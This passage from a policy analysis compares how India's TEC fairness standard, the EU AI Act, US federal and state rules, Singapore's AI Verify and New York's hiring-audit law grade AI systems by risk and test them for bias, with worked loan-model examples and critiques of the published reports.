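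The standard includes both scores, but it probably did not adopt 10% and 0.9 as universal pass marks. The 2025 description of the standard mentions neither figure. Under that description, assessors set thresholds for the specific use, and a Fairness Score near 1 is only a sign of little bias. The two figures are therefore best treated as the 2022 paper's proposal.

Although the paper calls for limits that depend on context, its procedure recommends a fixed band so that people can compare systems. If a high risk grade narrowed the band to 5%, the pass mark for high-risk systems would be 0.95, so a low-risk system scoring 0.92 would pass but a high-risk one would not. Anyone comparing two certificates would then need to know the risk grade behind each.

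### Getting a certificate, with or without the training data

The 2022 paper also proposes a 12-step procedure for certifying systems. The certifier first identifies the protected attributes, decides which groups are privileged and unprivileged, and defines the tolerance band, then checks the training data for bias. After training, the certifier runs the system on test data, calculates the three metrics for its decisions, plots them against the band, and works out the Bias Indexes and the Fairness Score. The certifier can then issue a certificate based on these results. The paper recommends recertifying systems periodically.

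The procedure has no rule for conflicting results. A certifier testing the model with the 20-point gap would see one metric far outside the band but a Bias Index just inside the limit, and would have to decide which mattered more.

Developers may also refuse to hand over their training data. The certifier then skips the data check and tests the system on a dataset that is as close to unbiased as possible for every protected attribute, so that any gap in the results can be attributed to the system. The certificate should state that statistical parity and disparate impact were not checked because the training data were unavailable. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a law could require developers to share the data for some uses.

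This disclosure matters because withholding data can improve the score. The paper gives no separate formula for this case, but the obvious approach is to leave out the two missing metrics. For the loan model, if its error rates stay the same on the new test data, this lowers the Bias Index from 0.106 to 0.078 and raises the Fairness Score from 0.894 to 0.922, past the 0.9 mark. A reader who looked only at the score might conclude that a bank that withheld data had a fairer model than an identical bank that shared it.

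The certifier also has to find suitable test data. If a lender shares nothing, the certifier must collect or construct a set of borrowers whose outcomes and group membership are known, which may be hard for an attribute such as caste.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that whoever picks the protected attributes, or decides which group counts as privileged, can manipulate the result. The procedure also checks each attribute separately because, according to the paper, testing combinations is too difficult. It could therefore miss bias against a group defined by two attributes, such as older women.

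### Checklists for what the score cannot see

A good Fairness Score is of little use if it was measured on the wrong population. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) divides the life of an AI system into seven layers and gives 53 checks, a few for each layer.

| Layer | One of the checks |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements, context and purpose | How did the team decide the tolerance limits? |
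| 2. Data collection and selection | How old is the dataset? |
| 3. Pre-processing and feature engineering | Does cleaning the data remove many records from one group? |
| 4. Algorithm | Do reviews keep developers' own biases out of the model? |
| 5. Training | Which fairness metrics did the team use, and why? |
| 6. Independent audit | Has the auditor checked every protected attribute? |
| 7. Usage | Do the groups make up the same shares of users as of the training data? |

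Agarwal and Agarwal's case study is a model for predicting loan repayment, trained on a German credit dataset and then proposed for use in an Asian country. After a correction for sex bias, it scored just over 0.9. The checks on context, data and usage nevertheless raised serious doubts, because the economy was different, the data were out of date, and the dataset lacked some attributes that needed protection in the new country. They concluded that the score gave a misleading impression of fairness.

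The checklists complement a risk questionnaire but cannot replace it. Many of their questions are open-ended and carry no points, so they cannot produce a grade. They are better for helping a tester decide what to examine. If the answer about the age of the German model's data had gone into a graded questionnaire, it could have triggered a demand for new test data from the country of use.

### Nishpaksh, the software version

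OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI* (2024) reports that TEC signed an agreement with the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi to build tools for assessing the risk of bias. TEC signed a similar agreement with Amrita University. In January 2026, two researchers from the Delhi institute and Agarwal presented Nishpaksh, which takes the user through the standard's three steps in a web dashboard. Prakash and colleagues say it is India's first open-source tool for complying with the standard.

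The user begins by rating seven domains from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk):

| Domain | What the user considers |
|---|---|
| Data | Historical bias, missing groups, inconsistent labels |
| Model | Choice of features, and whether the model performs equally well across groups |
| Pipeline and infrastructure | Data leaks, and whether efficiency has taken priority over fairness |
| Interface and integration | Barriers that make the system harder for some groups to use |
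| Deployment | Differences between the training data and live cases |
| Human oversight | Whether people's interventions reduce bias or add to it |
| Whole system | Differences in error rates, and bias along a user's whole path |

The circularity in this scale comes from both its definition of "high", which includes unequal error rates, and its model and whole-system domains, which include questions about performance across groups. A bank with a new model can guess the answers, or it can run a quick test first and use the result to plan a thorough one. The second option would be sensible, but a careless quick test could produce a low grade and so exempt the bank from the thorough one.

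The labels are also inconsistent. On the numerical scale, "high" is 4 and "very high" is 5. In the grade descriptions, "high" is the top grade and "medium-high" is the one below it. A user who rates a domain "high" could therefore enter either 4 or 5.

The descriptions are also in an odd order. "Medium" describes teams that use standard methods without explicit attention to bias, yet it is a lower risk grade than "medium-high", which describes teams with basic protocols and partial oversight. Taken literally, a company that has begun to check its systems could get a worse grade than one that has never thought about bias.

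Neither set of five labels matches the standard's high, medium and low. Prakash and colleagues' tool combines the ratings into one risk score, weighting technical and procedural items differently, but their paper gives neither the weights nor a way to convert the score into three grades. If the loan model's combined score is 3.6, the bank could reasonably grade its risk as medium or high. Under the standard, that choice should affect how much data the test needs.

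In Nishpaksh, the risk category goes into the final report, but it is hard to find anything else that depends on it. The user specifies the type of model and the task, then selects metrics and limits to suit the sector, so a hospital can have different limits from a recruiter. The paper describes no rule that tightens a limit or enlarges the test when the risk score is higher. Users can make that connection themselves, but they can also grade a system as high risk and then run the default test.

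The software handles small samples better. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the metrics, which gives a 95% confidence interval for each metric. With ten applicants per group, the interval would be wide enough to show how little the test had established.

Nishpaksh also changes the Bias Index to measure each metric's distance from the result of a "baseline fair" model instead of from the ideal value. If the baseline's approval rate for good borrowers is 10 percentage points lower in group B than in group A, a model with the same gap gets no penalty for it. The score therefore depends on how fair the baseline is, and a Nishpaksh score of 0.9 may not mean the same as 0.9 from the 2022 formula.

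### Who should be tested, and by whom

BSA supported TEC's aim but wanted the standard to cover only high-risk uses of AI. It gave speech-to-text tools as an example of low risk, in contrast to AI for procedures in operating theatres. Under this proposal, the questionnaire would decide whether a system needs testing under the standard, not just how to adjust the test. That would save money on harmless systems, but a wrong answer could let a high-risk system skip the test. Speech-to-text is also not always low risk, since risk depends on the specific use, as BSA itself argued. A tool that mishears some accents is a nuisance in a note-taking app but could do real damage in a hospital or a court.

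BSA also found the draft's detailed methods for testing and scoring too prescriptive, given that the draft itself acknowledged that the right metrics depend on context. BSA preferred a list of factors for organisations to consider. A list would suit unusual systems better, but if each organisation chose its own method, nobody could compare the results, and comparison was a main reason for having a Fairness Score.

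Another objection, from BSA, was that the draft did not separate the duties of developers from those of deployers, the organisations that use a system. If the bank buys its loan model, neither the bank nor the seller could fill in the whole questionnaire alone, because the seller knows where the training data came from, while the bank knows how staff use the results and what customers complain about.

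The sharpest disagreement was about independent audits. According to BSA, the draft raised the possibility that regulators in some sectors would require certificates from outside auditors, which would make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice. BSA wanted self-assessment, arguing that AI auditors had no professional bodies to train or govern them, that audit quality would vary and probably follow price, and that sharing sensitive personal data with auditors created privacy risks. The association had an interest in the outcome because its members, including Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, sell AI systems and would have to open them to auditors.

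Agarwal and colleagues had argued that independent certificates would help organisations that buy AI. Many of these organisations lack the money or expertise to test a system, and they have little reason to take a developer's word that it is fair. A neutral body could certify it for them, as already happens with security certificates for websites. Agarwal and Agarwal add that governments could require a certificate from companies bidding on public contracts.

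BSA's complaint about the lack of agreed auditing criteria partly supports TEC's project, since a standard is one way to create them. Its doubts about the auditors are harder to dismiss, because the proposed procedure lets the certifier choose the protected attributes, the privileged groups and the test data, and those choices can change the result. A poorly trained auditor could follow every step and still certify a biased system. But a developer testing its own product has the same freedom and a stronger motive to misuse it.

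The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because Agarwal and Agarwal would let a separate in-house team do the audit if it didn't help build the model. Such a team could catch honest mistakes, but it still works for a company that wants to launch the product. OpenGov Asia describes the final standard as suitable for both self-assessment and independent audit, so TEC did not fully adopt BSA's position.

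NASSCOM (2023) was more supportive of the draft. It agreed that industry needed uniform metrics but doubted that one standard could suit every sector, because biases and the meaning of fairness differ between sectors. It recommended that TEC test the draft with the telecoms regulator, and that the securities regulator and the central bank set up sandboxes, where companies could test products under supervision before launch. It also suggested trying the draft on the government's own AI, including Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to identify airline passengers. That would have tested how well a standard designed mainly for tabular data works on images.

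NASSCOM also asked TEC to remove the notes under the checklist for classifying risk, because they could prejudice the auditor. For example, if a note beside a question about training data said that public datasets were usually reliable, an auditor might tick the low-risk answer without checking. But notes can also help auditors understand a question in the same way. Without them, two auditors might define "representative data" differently. It seems better to keep the notes that define terms and remove only those that hint at the expected answer.

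NASSCOM's list ended with a proposal to label AI products according to their fairness score, to help users who know less about a product than its seller does. The label would also have to show the Bias Indexes, or a good result for age could hide a poor one for caste.

### Images, text and language models

In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues proposed extending the standard to images, free text and generative AI, including large language models.

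Testers can record visible characteristics in an image dataset, such as each person's apparent age and gender, in a table and then check which groups are missing. They can also test a model on a dataset from a different source, since a model that does well only on its own data may have learned the quirks of that collection. Testers could also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. If a map showed that a model for diagnosing skin disease relied on the background of the photograph, a tester would have good reason to distrust the model.

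For text, the proposal includes the Word Embedding Association Test. Language software often represents words as lists of numbers, with related words close together. The test measures whether "engineer" is closer to "he" and "nurse" closer to "she". A related test does the same with whole sentences. Another approach is to swap "he" and "she" in the test material and check whether the model performs equally well on both versions.

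Testers of language models could also have the model write about different groups and compare the tone, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. These tests may have no record of a correct decision, such as whether a borrower repaid, so the equal opportunity difference often has no direct equivalent.

The extension would take more than adding metrics to a list, because the Bias Index requires a number with a known ideal value for each metric, and a saliency map is an image that doesn't provide one. Even the tests that produce numbers use different scales, so a distance of 0.1 may be trivial on a word association test but not in loan approvals. The proposals describe techniques but set no tolerance bands, so TEC would have to set limits for a chatbot before a risk grade could tighten them.

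TEC had apparently not published a revised edition by January 2026, when Prakash and colleagues were still implementing the 2023 standard. Their tool worked mainly with tables, and support for images and text was planned. *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* reports that TEC had meanwhile turned to a separate voluntary standard on the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure, with comments due by December 15, 2024.

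The Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, has taken a different approach from TEC's, closer to the alignment with international standards that BSA requested. Its draft *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) would adopt a 2021 international technical report word for word. A companion draft (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2025) would do the same with a 2024 specification on reducing unwanted bias in systems that classify cases or predict numbers. If the Bureau adopts both, Indian companies will have two more documents on bias to consult alongside TEC's.

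## European and American rules that grade by type of use

Canada and India both ask questions about a system and work out a grade from the answers. The European Union's AI Act and several American rules instead start from a list of high-risk uses. The European list includes deciding whether a person is creditworthy, so the bank's loan model is high risk regardless of how its project manager would answer ten questions about it. These rules use questions only to settle whether a system fits an item on the list or an exception to it, without scoring the answers.

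### Two routes to high risk in Europe

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four classes of risk. The law bans practices with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, it mainly requires that users be told they are dealing with AI. It sets almost no requirements for minimal-risk systems.

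Under Article 6, a system can be high risk in two ways. One is product safety: the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. Software for robot-assisted surgery is an example. The other is use in one of the ways listed in Annex III, which has eight areas:

| Area | An example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
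| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the electricity supply |
| Education | Scoring exams |
| Employment | Sorting job applications |
| Essential services | Credit scoring, public benefits, pricing of life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum claims |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges interpret the law |

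Lawmakers have in effect judged severity in advance, for whole categories of use. This avoids the circularity in the Indian software's risk scale, because a bank can know the grade without knowing its model's error rates. But good controls don't lower the grade, so a careless lender's model gets the same grade as a careful lender's.

### Declaring that a listed system is harmless

The list has a way out. Under Article 6(3), a provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

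- It does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that somebody else makes, for example by translating the file.

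A listed system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high risk. Scoring loan applicants is profiling, so the bank's system is still high risk, even if a loan officer glances at refusals.

Systems that handle people's information without evaluating the people themselves are harder to grade. Suppose a company sells software that summarises asylum seekers' statements for the official who decides their claims. The company could call this preparatory work. But if the summaries leave out more detail when an interpreter was involved, some groups will get worse decisions, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether the software influences those decisions enough to count as high risk.

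The provider makes the first decision alone. It must document its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. An authority can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main amendment to the Act so far, kept the registration duty. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds. A journalist or a rejected applicant could therefore learn that a company considers its software for translating job applications preparatory, but not why. They could not look up the asylum software, because entries on migration and asylum go into a non-public section of the database.

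The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026. It released a draft with practical examples, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on May 19. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, puts the final version at the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice, a provider who departs from them will still need a good explanation for the regulator.

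### What the high-risk grade requires on bias

Three articles of the Act contain most of the provider's duties on bias. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand.

Under Article 10, providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the place and setting where people will use the system. This rule is meant to prevent mismatches such as offering the German credit model from the previous section to lenders in an Asian country.

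Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. It also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the feedback that can arise when a system keeps learning after launch and its biased outputs become training data. For example, a loan model that refuses most applicants from one district will collect few records of people there who repaid, and may learn to refuse even more of them.

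| Element of depth | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Groups and combinations | Data must suit the people affected; no fixed list of groups or combinations |
| Metrics | Provider chooses them in advance |
| Strictness of limits | Provider chooses them in advance |
| Amount of data | "Sufficiently representative", with no minimum |
| Independence of the tester | Provider assesses itself for most Annex III uses; an outside body may have to check some biometric systems and regulated products |
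| Repetition | Throughout the system's life, with no fixed interval |

The European grade therefore decides whether the law on AI requires a bias test at all. A Canadian department must test for bias at every impact level, whereas a European company with an unlisted system has no such duty under the Act, though discrimination law still applies to it. The grade does not vary the duties among listed systems. The same wording covers an exam-scoring tool and a tool used on asylum claims, and the provider decides how deeply to test either one.

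Fixing metrics and thresholds in advance is still useful, because the bank cannot calculate five metrics, find that predictive parity looks best and then claim it as the original standard. But the bank can choose predictive parity at the start if it expects a good result.

### Permission to use sensitive data

A bank cannot compare approval rates by ethnic group unless it knows applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high risk.

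For systems outside the high-risk class, the permission comes with no duty to test, so the grade still determines which companies must. A company may now have a legal basis for testing its car insurance model for ethnic bias, but it can also choose not to test.

A tester who uses sensitive data to look for bias must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job, and must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. The tester must also prevent other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Read literally, that last condition makes an independent audit difficult, because an outside auditor is another party. The bank might have to run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only the totals. Deletion also makes repeat tests harder, because a bank that finds a new gap two years later may no longer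 have the records that would show whether the gap is new.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment, adopted on July 8 and in force since July 27, postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most bans on unacceptable practices | February 2, 2025 |
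| Permission to use sensitive data for bias tests (Article 4a) | Already applies |
| Classification and duties for Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
| Classification and duties for products under Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

A high-risk system lawfully put on the market or into service before the relevant date is also exempt from the Act's duties until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council made clear that further units of the same type and model share this exemption. A bank that launches its loan model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting the duties on data and testing, while a rival that launched an identical model at Christmas would have to meet all of them, even though applicants at both banks would face the same risk. Public authorities do have a final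 deadline, so a benefits agency with an old model must comply by August 2030.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about bias could equally object to the delay, since the amendment barely changed the wording of the main duties on bias but postponed when they take effect.

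### The bias standard is still a draft

A European standard could supply the numbers missing from Article 10. Standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system complies with the duties the standard covers. Without such a standard, the bank has to argue that its own choice of groups, metrics and limits was adequate.

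European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows how late these standards are. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

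The one on bias is numbered prEN 18283, where "pr" marks a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, says that work began in November 2024 and lists an English draft for November 2026. The standard is to contain concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in model design. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the bank's specification accepts a 15-point gap in approval rates, the gap is arguably not unwanted, and the standard might do little about it unless the final text sets a minimum of its own.

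To make up lost time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional fast track for AI standards. National members and other interested parties comment on a draft, and if the result is positive, the standard skips the formal vote. Comments go into the next version. So if an equality group spots a serious gap in the draft on bias, the standard might still be published with that gap.

European standards bodies have also worked from a 2024 international specification on unwanted bias in classification and regression, the same kind of document that India's standards bureau wants to adopt. *Standardised bias*, an essay on the role of these bodies, points out that the document is a technical specification and not a full standard, and questions how feasible and legitimate it is to settle matters of fundamental rights through standard-setting. The objection has some force, because how large a gap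 between ethnic groups a lender may tolerate is a political question. Engineers on a committee have no special authority to answer it, though letting each lender decide is hardly more democratic.

### A questionnaire that follows the grade

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The bank would have to carry out the assessment even if it had bought its loan model from someone else.

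The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. The system already has its grade by this point, so the answers cannot lower it. A bank therefore has less reason to understate the risk than a Canadian department whose score is just above a boundary.

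On November 16, 2026, the Commission published a draft of the official questionnaire, which its AI Office wrote with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission is accepting feedback until January 15, 2027, and has invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the final version, and an online tool will help them fill it in. The duty begins on December 2, 2027. The 2026 amendment lets a deployer refer to or copy from its data protection assessment if it has already done one.

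Article 27 does not require the deployer to run a bias test. Like Canada's Gender-based Analysis Plus, the assessment can identify a group worth including in a bias test without measuring how the system treats that group.

The draft is also separate from the advice that the Commission's research department has issued. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is expressly not official guidance, sets out a method for EU-funded researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes what is apparently the same method. The researcher rates likelihood and severity for each right on a four-level, non-numerical scale and does not average across rights. If a loan model is likely to discriminate seriously but hardly affects privacy, the good result on privacy does not offset the bad one on discrimination.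 Canada's questionnaire lacks this protection, so a system with the worst possible effects on people could end up at Level II.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

American federal agencies also use a list, but it creates only a presumption. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists purposes for which agencies must presume that a system is high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits, loans and jobs.

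An agency can overturn the presumption by finding that a particular system does not fit the definition, and it must put that finding in writing. Much of the argument will be about the words "principal basis". Suppose an agency uses a model to rank disability claims and an officer then reads each file. The agency could say that the file is the principal basis for the decision and the ranking only a convenience. This may be true, or the officers may follow the ranking nearly every time. The bank manager's question about human review was the same, but here the answer can remove the whole grade. The agency could check by counting how often officers depart from the ranking, which would be better evidence than a job description.

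An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small pilots of limited length can be exempt too. In both cases the system keeps its high-impact label, so an outsider can notice the waiver or exemption more easily than a finding that the system was never high-impact. Agencies' public inventories of AI uses give some idea of how they apply these categories.

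For a system that stays in the high-impact class, the agency must run tests before deployment that reflect the results expected in the real world. If the vendor will not share the code or the data, the agency can send the system test cases and examine the outputs. The agency also writes an impact assessment that covers data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The agency continues to monitor the system after launch. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to adopt these practices or stop using the system.

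M-24-10 of March 2024 required agencies using AI that affected people's rights to look for significant differences in performance across demographic groups and to reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination. The 2025 memorandum that replaced it, issued under a new administration, keeps more of the earlier grading than of the bias test, and it does not spell out a comparison between groups. An agency could reasonably decide that a civil rights assessment needs such a comparison, but it could also report one overall accuracy figure.

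### Colorado and the insurance regulators

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was the American law most similar to the European list. A system was high risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Deployers were to assess each such system every year for risks of discrimination and record the metrics they used to evaluate it. Like the European Act, the law exempted narrow procedural tasks and tools that look for patterns in earlier decisions.

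The law was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026, largely to give themselves another session to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a state might design such a list than of what Colorado companies have to do now.

State insurance regulators leave more of the grading to the companies. In December 2023 their national association issued a model bulletin asking insurers to match their controls to their own assessment of the risk to consumers, taking account of the type of decision, the possible harm and how far humans are involved. Many states have since adopted the bulletin. The association then drew up a questionnaire for regulators to use when examining insurers, and planned to pilot it in a dozen states during 2026. Its four parts cover how much AI the insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details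 of its high-risk models, and the data those models use.

The questionnaire directs attention towards riskier models because an examiner can work from the first part to the third, but the step between them is its weak point. If an insurer classes its claims model as low risk, the examiner may never ask the detailed questions about it, unless they compare the full inventory with the insurer's short list of high-risk models and ask about the difference.

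### Lists and questions together

In 2022 the European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars, published model rules for automated decision systems in public administration. The rules combine the two approaches. They list systems that always need an impact assessment and systems that never do. For any other system, the authority answers a short screening questionnaire to find out whether it must do an impact assessment, which uses a second, standard questionnaire. If the system turns out to be high risk, independent experts audit the authority's report and the public can comment on it.

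This applies the questionnaire to systems that the drafters of the lists did not foresee, where it is most useful. The authority answers the screening questions itself, so a wrong answer can keep a system from reaching the experts, just as a wrong answer in Canada can keep one at Level I. But no answer can remove a system from the list of those that always need assessment.

In December 2025, Estonia's equality commissioner, who handles discrimination complaints, published a workbook for assessing the risk of bias in light of European law. The AI Act does not require anyone to use it, and completing it does not change a system's class. Under the Act's 2026 amendment, national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can get a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work, and that authority can demand it from the provider or deployer.

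### What a list catches and what it misses

A list of uses is harder to manipulate through small changes than a points score. With a points score, the bank's manager could lower the grade by changing one answer by two points, and nobody might notice. To avoid the European list, a provider has to describe the whole system differently, justify that description in writing, and register in an EU database. That takes more nerve, and a regulator has one claim to check instead of a hundred.

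The drawback is that a list can omit a harmful use. Annex III covers life and health insurance but not car insurance, or software that landlords use to choose tenants by their past complaints. When the European Parliament and Council extended the permission to use sensitive data, they gave the example of biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications, which can restrict people's rights even when the tools are not high risk. A taxi driver who loses a licence may be as badly off as someone who is refused a loan. Canada's questionnaire at least asks how serious and lasting such an effect would be, whatever the programme.

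The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Colorado's legislators listed housing from the start. Such differences suggest that a list reflects what its drafters happened to worry about, as well as how much harm each use can do.

A list is also coarse. It can require a bias test for both credit scoring and exam scoring, but it can't specify which system needs 50,000 test cases and which could be tested with 500. That depends on how many people the particular system affects, whether they can appeal, and how long a mistake will affect them, so somebody has to ask. The answers could set the depth of a test that the list already requires. A provider who understated the risk in an answer would then get a lighter test but could not avoid testing.

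## What standard reports contain and what a reviewer can check

A reviewer who did not see the grading or the bias test has to judge both from a report. In the loan example, the report included all ten answers, so the regulator could recompute the bank's grade and then check whether the testing matched the grade. Real report formats seldom allow both checks.

An ancestor of these formats is the model card, a short standard document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to accompany a trained model. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) summarises its nine sections: the model, its intended use, factors, metrics, training data, evaluation data, quantitative analyses, ethical questions, and caveats with recommendations. A card for the loan model would name sex and race under "factors" and give the approval and error rates for each group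 under "quantitative analyses". The card has no section for a risk grade.

### Canada and India: reports that include the grade

Canadian departments publish their completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments. An outsider can use the answers and the scoring rules to add up the points, check whether the department earned the discount, and recalculate the impact level. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the answers are true, and a reader would have to know the programme well to dispute an answer about how long a wrongful refusal affects someone.

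Nobody could repeat the bias test from this document, because the questions do not require departments to report selection rates, error rates or the number of people tested. A reader might learn that a benefits model works less well for older women and that the department considers this justified, but not whether the gap is 2 percentage points or 20. From Level II upward, departments also publish a peer review, in which the reviewer may choose to include such figures.

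Nishpaksh, the software for India's fairness standard, puts the grade and the test results in one report. The summary identifies the model and gives its risk category. A second part lists the sub-scores and the combined risk score, and a third contains all the user's answers, the charts and the findings. A reviewer can compare the answers with the category but needs the software's weights to recompute the combined score. The tool is open source, so an expert could presumably find the weights in the code.

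Printed metrics also let a reader catch mistakes. Prakash and colleagues tried Nishpaksh on COMPAS, a set of records about American criminal defendants, and published five metrics for each of three models. One is the average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Another is "equalized odds". The paper's formula for it adds the sizes of the same two gaps, so it should be at least twice as large. But for each model, the two metrics are the same size (0.176 for the first), probably because the software averaged the gaps instead of adding them.

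On all five metrics, the model labelled "fair" also has wider gaps than the one labelled racially biased, including a statistical parity difference of 0.187 against 0.106. Prakash and colleagues may have measured the two models on different protected attributes, but the table doesn't say which attribute was used for the fair model. A reader can notice both problems without the software or the data. The paper doesn't give a Fairness Score for any of the models, so readers can't check that part of the calculation.

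### AI Verify: 85 questions and three tests

Singapore's AI Verify combines a questionnaire with software tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample for a mock credit-risk model. Much of the text is placeholder, so it shows the format but provides no evidence about a real lender.

The questionnaire has 85 process checks under 11 principles, such as transparency and fairness. A "yes" means the company has documents showing it carried out the process. The sample has 32 yeses, 29 noes and 24 answers of "not applicable". The software also tests which inputs influence the model, how well it performs on altered data, and how its errors differ between groups.

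The summary page reports that 3 out of 3 tests ran successfully, which means only that the software finished them. A busy reader could easily mistake this for a pass, although the model's accuracy was 50% and fell to 26% on the altered data.

Age, gender and race are all inputs to the model, but the fairness test covers only gender, the attribute the company selected. One of its two metrics is the false discovery rate, the share of people the model puts in a class who don't belong there. The gaps between the two genders range from 0.006 to 0.04, and the report leaves the company to decide whether they are acceptable. It doesn't give the number of people of each gender, so a reader can't tell whether the figures are based on 50 borrowers or 50,000. Accuracy is also only 50%, so the gaps could be small because the model performs equally badly for both genders.

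The sample report has no risk grade either. One process check covers whether the company has assessed, among other things, the likelihood and severity of harm. The answer is yes, but the report doesn't include the assessment, so an outsider cannot read the grade, let alone recompute it. Someone with the toolkit, the model and the test data could repeat the fairness test fairly easily, since the report names both files.

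### New York's table of impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law does not grade tools by risk. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight can therefore avoid the audit.

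The published table must show the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. The employer also publishes the source of the data, the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may omit its ratio but must explain why and still give its size and selection rate.

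The group sizes make the table easy to check, and they reveal a discrepancy in the city's own example. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table of combinations, it selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 in total. The combinations add up to the totals in the table by sex, so the error is probably in the table by race. Correcting it lowers the ratio to 0.84, which is a noticeable gap rather than a negligible one. The codified version, Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, still contains the same figures.

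For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a gap among the people an employer considers. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning the two rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

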